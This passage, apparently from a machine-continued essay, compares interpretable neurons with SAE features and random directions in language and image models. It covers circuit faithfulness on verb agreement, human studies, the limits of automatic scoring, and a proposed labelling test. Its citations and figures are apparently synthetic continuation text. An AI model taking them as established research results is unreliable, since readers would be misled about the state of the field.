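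Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the result look more favourable to single units. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons. Most of those neurons could still have two jobs, one for each sign, so the 90% is not the share of neurons that respond to one feature. Counting poles is still reasonable if we read the sign along with the activation, and some neurons may make little use of one pole.

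The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 measure different things in different models, so the rise does not show how much the neurons or the tools have improved. The first is the share of neurons for which an automatic description predicted over half the variance. The second is an estimate of the share of poles that have one main job, allowing for related offshoots.

A description might also predict a neuron's firings well in encyclopedia articles but fail on harder text. testingthewaters asks which documents the Goodfire results came from and suggests harder ones, including invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, random strings of words, unusual tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. testingthewaters also proposes a useful minimum standard, that we should learn more about what the model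 will do from the description than from reading the prompt.

### Neurons compared with learned directions

Even if many neurons are polysemantic, they may be no worse than the alternatives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features by counting how many of each it takes to explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

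They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. If m is the score difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. Suppose the full model gives 4, the circuit alone gives 3.8 and nothing gives 0.5. The faithfulness is then 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. The group also ran the test the other way round, with only the circuit's units at their averages. If the score difference then falls almost to 0.5, the circuit has left out little that matters.

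About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which is about as few units as SAE features required. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers treated each entry of the MLP layer's output vector as a unit, although that vector is the sum of all the neurons' contributions. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing the usual method of estimating each unit's effect with a more accurate one closed the remaining gap. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

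The group plausibly attributes the difference to the nonlinear function in an MLP, which acts on each neuron separately and so favors aligning features with neurons during training. Nothing comparable acts on the individual entries of the layer's output.

A small circuit does not show that each of its neurons has only one function. A neuron that helps with verb agreement could also help with password cracking, and the circuits for both could still be small. Arora and colleagues show that a researcher who wants to explain one behaviour doesn't need to train an SAE first. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of an SAE, which leaves out part of what the model computes.

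Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned directions in image networks through three online experiments with 481 participants. Participants saw the images that most activated a neuron, or a direction learned by an SAE or a similar method, and had to recognise a common visual pattern and find it in new images. Learned directions were consistently easier to interpret than neurons, and their advantage grew in deeper layers.

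This is better evidence than ratings by the researchers who proposed a method, and it counts against treating neurons as the natural choice everywhere. But it is a limited test of Cammarata's claim, because the two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, are about a decade old, and Cammarata reports messy deep layers in old image networks. The experiments also used the strongest activations, so they show that a unit's top images have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same for random directions.

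In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in image networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In language models, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used automatic scores to compare learned features with several baselines. Learned features have a negative bias that removes weak activations, which might make any direction seem easier to interpret, so the researchers also scored the features without it. The features still did much better than neurons or random directions.

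But a high automatic score does not guarantee that a feature reflects anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights scored about as well as those trained on real models. Korznikov and colleagues got similar results when they left parts of the SAE random instead. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and could interpret little except features that responded to a single token. So a person reading carefully may detect a difference that automatic scores miss, at least in a small model.

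### A test that could settle the dispute

For a fair test, researchers would first decide how strong an activation has to be and what counts as one job. They would then draw poles at random from several families of language model, because the 90% estimate comes mainly from Qwen3-32B and the measurements of modes from one other Qwen model. They would mix in SAE features and random directions, apply the same threshold to each, and not tell the labellers which was which.

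The labellers would write a description from one set of texts and test it on another, which would include hard negatives and the unusual material that testingthewaters lists. They would report recall, and precision calculated at the rate at which each unit fires in ordinary text. For gated neurons, the researchers should report both the number of poles that respond to one feature and the number of whole neurons that do.

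If Cammarata's view is right, most neurons will pass the full test and far fewer random directions will. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among the baselines for their circuit analysis. If random directions passed nearly as often as neurons, the apparent clarity would come from the texts or from the method of description. If SAE features passed much more often than neurons on hard negatives, the older argument for learned directions would still hold.

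A test of 400 randomly chosen poles would be large enough. An estimate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so disagreements over what counts as one job are likely to matter more than sampling error. Having several people label the same poles would show how large those disagreements are. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim but had not published it by late November 2026.
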